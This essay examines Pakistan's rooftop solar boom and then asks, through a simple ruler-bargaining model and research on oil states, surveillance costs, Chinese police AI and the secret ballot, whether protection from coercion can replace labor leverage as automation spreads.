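Nobody knows exactly how much solar capacity Pakistan has, because many owners never registered their panels. Ember's *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* cites one group's estimate of 27.5 gigawatts, based on satellite images, and another's of 33, based on a survey of 5,300 households and businesses. China had exported 47 gigawatts of panels to Pakistan by June 2025, which sets a rough upper limit. Even the lowest estimate is very large, and Pakistan's official planners barely anticipated it.

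Solar panels have made people in Pakistan more secure. When a disruption in the Strait of Hormuz threatened the country's fuel imports in March 2026, small solar systems kept generating electricity, according to Renewables First's *From solar panels to storage Pakistan's battery rush begins*. One family told DW that its energy bill had fallen by about 80% and that it had had no power cuts since installing solar.

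Most Pakistani homes with rooftop solar probably still need the grid after dark. TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025* reports that 7.3 million of about 40 million households had rooftop solar, and that home users accounted for 2.4 gigawatt-hours of the lithium-ion batteries imported in 2025. That averages about 0.33 kilowatt-hours per solar household, enough to run the fans, lights, refrigerator and router in the earlier example for 80 minutes. Some homes also have older lead-acid batteries, which add to that storage.

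The benefits are also uneven. Payne Institute's *Pakistan’s Solar Surge* gives adoption rates of 38% among low-spending households and 88% among high-spending ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 7.3 million figure, which implies 18% overall, unless they include very small systems or come from an unrepresentative sample. But the gap between rich and poor is plausible, and it can raise bills for people who stay on the grid. If 100 households share $1,000 in fixed costs, each pays $10. If 40 leave, the other 60 each pay almost $17.

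Pakistan's solar boom doesn't show that solar power would survive a hostile state, because the government wasn't trying to cut off its opponents. Police could find panels in satellite images as easily as researchers did. But millions of people own panels legally, so finding one reveals nothing about its owner's politics, unlike finding an illegal dish on an Iranian roof. A protective tool may therefore be safest when so many people already use it for ordinary reasons that it attracts no attention.

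Pakistan bought almost all its solar panels from China, and cheap Chinese manufacturing is also driving its battery boom. This dependence causes harm more slowly than dependence on a satellite network does. If China stopped exporting panels tomorrow, those already on Pakistani roofs could keep working for decades, although owners would eventually struggle to replace batteries and inverters.

An inverter connected to the internet may be vulnerable to remote shutdown. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. A household can avoid this risk by keeping its inverter offline, if the manufacturer designed it to work without a connection.

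## Whether protection from coercion can replace the power to withhold labor

A family with its own solar panels is hard to threaten with a blackout. But a government that gains nothing from the family's work may have no reason to threaten the family or help it. Whether defensive technology can replace the power to withhold labor depends on how rulers treat people who are well protected but whose work they don't need.

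### A ruler with three choices

A simple bargaining model with invented numbers can help illustrate the answer. Suppose a ruler's economy yields 100 units of income a year, 70 of which depend on people working willingly. The ruler wants to keep as much of this income as possible and can bargain with the people, ignore them or coerce them.

Bargaining means giving people a share in return for their work, such as wages, schools, courts or a say in government. If the ruler ignores people instead, they stop working, and the ruler keeps only the 30 units that don't depend on them. If the ruler coerces them, they work badly, so the ruler recovers only 60% of the other 70 units, or 42. If police, prisons and surveillance cost 10 units, the ruler ends up with 30 + 42 − 10 = 62.

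The ruler will therefore accept any bargain that leaves the ruler at least 62, and the people can claim up to 38. Now suppose encryption and other defenses raise the ruler's losses from coercion to 40. Coercion then yields only 30 + 42 − 40 = 32, so the people can claim up to 68. That is 30 more than before, although they work no harder and threaten nobody.

Now suppose machines do nearly everything, and only 5 units depend on people's work. The ruler gets 95 units by ignoring people. Coercing them would recover 3 more but use up 10, so the ruler wouldn't do it. People can claim up to 5 units, whether coercion uses up 10 or 40.

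If *L* is the income that depends on willing work and *c* is the cost of coercion, people can claim at most the smaller of *L* and 0.4*L* + *c*. The table shows how the benefit of defense shrinks as work loses its value.

| Income that depends on willing work | Largest claim if coercion costs 10 | Largest claim if coercion costs 40 | Gain from defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 38 | 68 | 30 |
| 40 | 26 | 40 | 14 |
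| 20 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In this model, protection from coercion cannot replace the power to withhold labor. It can greatly increase labor leverage where that leverage exists, but people can never claim more than the ruler would lose if they refused to work. Protection could still matter slightly in the bottom row if AI let the ruler coerce people with extremely few resources. If coercing everyone took only 1 unit, the ruler would gain by forcing the last 3 units out of them, and their largest claim would fall from 5 to 3. Defenses could restore it to 5, but not to 38.

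The model measures bargaining power, which is only part of what makes a life go well. Someone with no bargaining power is still much better off free than jailed for criticizing a ruler. The model also assumes that people act together. If they can't, the ruler can replace them one at a time, and each gets much less.

It also leaves out goodwill, which could matter more as machines make the ruler richer. If the economy grew to 1,000 units and the ruler gave away 4% out of kindness or pride, people would receive 40, slightly more than the 38 they could once bargain for. But they could do little if the ruler's successor stopped giving.

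### Rulers who lived on oil

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil resemble the ruler in the bottom row, because an oil field produces a lot of money with few workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East.

Ross tested several explanations and found at least limited support for each. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends money. It also pays for stronger security forces. Growth based on oil also may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

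Countries with oil may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods as their reliance on natural resources changed. They found no link between greater reliance and authoritarian rule. In many of their calculations, resources even seemed to help democracy.

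*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reexamined the same data, which go back to 1800, and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting a country as a producer from $100 to $500 of oil income per person, the difference grew to five times as often.

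They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, so the profits went to rulers instead. By the same reasoning, AI's effect on a government may depend on whether that government collects the profits from AI, as well as on how many workers AI replaces.

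Scholars still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy or civil liberties in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* But Schmoll and Swenson see substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian governments, and Ross (2015) calls the evidence for this robust in a review of the research. The narrower claim about authoritarian stability is the safest one to apply to AI.

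The evidence on oil is also less discouraging for people who already live in a democracy. Haber and Menaldo's critics, like most researchers in this debate, mainly ask whether oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic, not whether it destroys democracies. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Venezuela was also a democracy when its government took over the oil industry in 1976, and it no longer is, so already being a democracy does not guarantee that a country will stay one.

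Qatar also complicates the model. Foreigners make up roughly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work, yet for decades their employers could stop them from changing jobs or leaving the country. Qatar needed foreign workers as a group, but it could deport any one of them and hire another. Its citizens receive free health care and other generous benefits, although the economy depends much less on their labor. Doing work that a country needs is therefore not enough to give people leverage, and a ruler may treat people well for reasons other than needing their labor.

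The comparison with oil may still understate the future danger. Even the richest oil states need people to staff their ministries, fly their aircraft and guard their palaces. A government with very capable AI and robots might need far fewer people.

### How many people repression needs

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political scientist Gene Sharp argued that all of a ruler's power comes from other people, who obey, run the ruler's offices, supply skills and punish anyone who disobeys. In his view, the ruler falls if enough of these people stop cooperating.

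Repression is work, and the people who do it can refuse. Sharp's argument accounts for this, but the bargaining model treats coercion as something a ruler simply buys. A ruler who did not need the labor of miners or teachers might still have to bargain with the police.

East Germany relied on many people to monitor and control its citizens. In 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and more than 170,000 informants. That October, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police officers, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. The crowd was far larger than officials had expected, and they held their forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

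Technology had made some of this work much cheaper before the recent advances in AI. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect continuously for 28 days.

| Method | Agents' time needed | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly following a car with five other cars | Five agents at all times | $184,800 | $275 |
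| Following a radio beeper in the car | Two agents at all times | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker in the car | About four hours in total | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company, at the lowest price | Almost none | $30 | $0.04 |

Almost all the savings come from labor. Agents' pay makes up $250 of the $275 hourly cost of following a suspect with five cars. The beeper saved little labor because somebody still had to drive behind the suspect. GPS saved much more because agents only had to install and remove the tracker.

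These estimates leave out the cost of equipment and analysis, which used to limit mass surveillance even when collecting data was cheap. Suppose a government wants to track 10,000 critics. Following their cars would take 50,000 agents on duty at all times. Phone data would cost about $300,000 for 28 days at the lowest price in the table. If an analyst spent ten minutes a day on each person, the government would also need about 200 analysts. AI could do much of their work, which would save money and leave fewer people who might leak the list.

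Bankston and Soltani propose that if a new surveillance method costs less than a tenth as much as the old one, American courts should treat its use as a violation of the reasonable expectations of privacy that the Constitution protects. The law would then replace the cost barrier that technology had removed. This can work only where the police obey the courts.

Defensive technology can restore some of a government's dependence on people who could refuse to cooperate, without a court's help. Encryption, for example, pushes the police back toward slower methods such as seizing phones and recruiting informants. These methods require more officers and informants, any of whom could refuse or warn the target. The most useful defenses may therefore be those that force a government to use more people, even if they cost it little more money. This advantage would disappear if machines could also make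 arrests and question people.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress protest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined reports of local unrest with records of local government purchases. After unrest, police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras.

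It is hard to tell whether these purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The researchers used the weather, which affects how many people protest but not how much AI the police already have. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally cause in each area, then checked whether the weather had a smaller effect where police had previously bought more AI.

Weather that favored unrest had about a quarter less effect where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) higher. The reduction was about half where police had more of both AI and cameras. AI bought by other government agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not come only from better-run cities buying more technology.

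The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about half, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But their results on staffing are directly relevant to Sharp's argument. Local police hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Chinese repression still needs people, but the software seems to be reducing how many of them have to face a crowd.

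Repression may also help make later repression easier. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Governments without their own AI industry can therefore benefit too.

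The political scientist Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that digital surveillance led Chinese counties to arrest more activists and spend more on security, while providing fewer public goods. The bargaining model would predict this when surveillance becomes cheaper. If 70 units depend on people's work, cutting the cost of coercion from 10 to 2 lowers the most they can claim from 38 to 30. Defenses that made surveillance expensive again could reverse that loss, as long as the government still needed people's work.

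### What people own

Defense would be more useful to people without labor leverage if they owned something worth protecting. Suppose they own the land, machines or shares that produce 20 of the 100 units, another 5 units depend on their work, and the ruler controls the remaining 75. If the ruler could seize their property and force them to work at a cost of 10 units, and got 3 units from the forced work, the ruler would end up with 75 + 20 + 3 − 10 = 88, leaving them with at most 12.

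If the same crackdown cost 40, the ruler would end up with only 58 and would do better to leave the citizens alone and keep 75. The citizens could then keep their 20 units and bargain for up to 5 more. Defense therefore raises the most they can secure from 12 to 25, but it would add nothing if they had no property.

Technology protects some kinds of property better than others. A person can keep a computer at home or memorize the key to a cryptocurrency account, though the police can still break down the door or threaten her. A share in an AI company is harder to protect this way because it is essentially an entry in a register. The shareholder depends on courts, since encryption can't make the company pay a dividend.

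A right to public money is even easier to take away. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans owned no individual part of the fund. Voters then elected a governor who had promised larger dividends, but the state has usually paid less than the old formula would have given.

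Many people also own very little. The poorer half of American households holds only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. If AI made labor almost worthless tomorrow, perfect protection for property would mostly benefit the rich. It could also make redistribution harder, since tools that hide savings from a dictator can hide a billionaire's fortune from the tax office. People who own little would need to acquire a much larger share of the economy before ownership could replace the power to withhold labor.

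### Surviving neglect

People might not need a share of the ruler's income if they could produce enough for themselves. Suppose they need 15 units to live decently but can claim only 5. Solar panels, gardens, workshops and AI running at home could supply the other 10. Self-sufficiency wouldn't give them more influence over the ruler, but it would help them survive if the ruler neglected them. It would also help workers who still had leverage, because a union whose members had their own food and electricity could strike for longer.

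City dwellers would find food the hardest need to meet on their own. The world uses about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. Tehran has roughly 12,000 people per square kilometer, or about 83 square meters per resident, including streets and buildings. Better farming methods could narrow this gap, but city dwellers would still have to trade for most of their food. They would also struggle to make their own medicines or microchips.

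Self-sufficient people are also in danger if someone powerful wants what they have. Around 1800, landlords in the western Highlands and islands of Scotland made large profits from kelp, seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make an ingredient of soap and glass. The work required many laborers, so landlords supported a law in 1803 that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed, many of the same estates wanted their tenants gone. Some evicted them or paid for their passage overseas, and rented the land to sheep farmers.

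The tenants grew much of their own food, but on land they didn't own. The danger was eviction, because the land was worth more to the landlord without them. In an automated economy, land, water and electricity might similarly be worth more if people weren't using them. Protection from force would then matter a great deal to people whose labor was worth nothing, although the bargaining model shows no benefit to them from it. They would need both a legal right to their homes and the ability to hold on to them.

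### The threat to disrupt

People can also hurt a ruler who doesn't need them by damaging what the machines produce. Suppose only 5 of 100 units of output depend on their work, but they could destroy another 30 by blocking roads, cutting cables or hacking computers. Ignoring them would leave the ruler with 65. If coercion could prevent the damage and used up 10 units, the ruler would keep 88, so people could claim only 12. If it used up 40, the ruler would keep only 58, and would rather give people up to 35 to avoid the disruption. Defense makes this threat more valuable, as it does a strike.

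Oman's history suggests that the threat of revolt can win people better public services. Its rulers faced a long rebellion in the region of Dhofar, in which thousands of people died, and they expanded public services partly to win people over. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare when they fear a mass uprising.

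Defensive acceleration and related approaches rule out this way of regaining leverage because it depends on attack, and they would also make it harder. Verified software and a resilient electricity grid protect both the ruler's data centers and a village clinic. If better defenses cut the damage people could do from 30 units to 5, their largest claim would fall from 35 to 10, even if coercion still cost 40. Stronger defenses everywhere would make the world safer but leave people whose labor is no longer needed with fewer ways to pressure a ruler.

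Buterin has a good reason to accept that drawback. If a city's poorest residents can force concessions by threatening to disrupt it, so can terrorists or a hostile AI. The gains from disruption would also go to whichever groups could do the most harm, rather than to the people who most need them.

Peaceful disruption is easier to defend. Protesters can sit in a road or surround a building site without hurting anyone, and officials may find it embarrassing to drag them away. But this too works best when removing protesters takes many officers, some of whom might sympathize with the protest.

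### Using defense to buy time

A strong reply from defenders of these programs is that people still have leverage from their labor. Defense adds the most to people's bargaining power in the top row of the table, where the ruler still depends on their work. People could use that extra power to win ownership, legal rights or limits on automated weapons before it fades.

As a rough illustration of the model, suppose the income that depends on people's work falls steadily from 70 units to 5 over 20 years, and people can force the ruler to accept a lasting settlement as long as they can claim at least 30. If coercion costs 10, their claim falls below 30 after about 6 years. If defense raises that cost to 40, this takes about 12 years, twice as long.

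The extra time depends on when people install the defenses. If they finish in the fifth year, they get the full benefit. If they finish in the tenth, they will already have spent almost four years with too little leverage, and will then have about two more years to negotiate. If they finish in the thirteenth, it will be too late to win a settlement. A ruler who expected people's leverage to fall would also have a reason to delay negotiations, or to crack down before the defenses were ready. Some of the defenses might only offset surveillance getting cheaper over the same years.

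A settlement also has to last after the people who won it lose their leverage. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote because a promise of higher spending would not have been credible, since the elites could have broken it once the danger of revolution had passed. The vote was more convincing because it gave people power over future decisions.

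By the same reasoning, a promise of a yearly payment from AI profits would be a poor settlement if the government could cancel it later. Giving people their own shares would be somewhat better. But both depend on somebody enforcing the settlement, so people would also need a say in who can command automated police and soldiers. They would have to win that say before the ruler had enough of these machines to do without human police and soldiers.

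The order in which AI replaces workers therefore matters. If it replaces office workers first, there may be years when the economy needs fewer people but the ruler still needs soldiers who could refuse to fire. If it replaces police and soldiers first, coercion could become easy while most people still have jobs. Their position would then be much weaker than it appeared from employment figures. The changes in Chinese police hiring are a small sign that some automation of police work has already begun.

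### Protecting votes and organizing

The other reply is that people win many of their rights through politics, and defensive tools protect their ability to take part in it. The secret ballot is an old example. When votes were public, a landlord could evict a tenant for voting against the landlord's preferred candidate. The secret ballot let the tenant vote freely, even though it didn't make his work any more valuable.

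In *Land and Power* (2008), the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson studied Chile's introduction of an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before the reform, right-wing parties did better in areas where many farm workers lived on large estates, but afterward this difference largely disappeared. Landowners had been able to control their workers' votes, and the secret ballot's protection from coercion ended much of that control. Later governments took large amounts of land from the estates and gave some of it to the people who worked there.

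Encrypted messaging could also protect people planning a political party, a protest or a campaign for a share of AI profits. Such protections don't depend on voters being useful to the economy, so they could keep working after most voters had lost their jobs. For countries that already hold fair elections, this makes them a better answer than buying time, because citizens could vote for a settlement even after strikes were no longer a serious threat.

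Elections decide who governs only if officials accept the results. In 1973, the Chilean army overthrew the elected government, and the secret ballot gave voters no way to stop it. Modern cryptography could let every citizen check that officials had counted the votes correctly. But if a president ignored the count, the proof would help only if judges, officials and soldiers refused to obey him. Once machines do those people's jobs, the outcome depends on whose orders the machines follow.

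A democracy would therefore need to settle who controls such machines before relying on them, while its voters can still remove the leaders who make the rules. People living under a dictator would first have to win fair elections, probably while the dictator still needs their work. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that autocrats with another source of income are much less likely to grant such elections.
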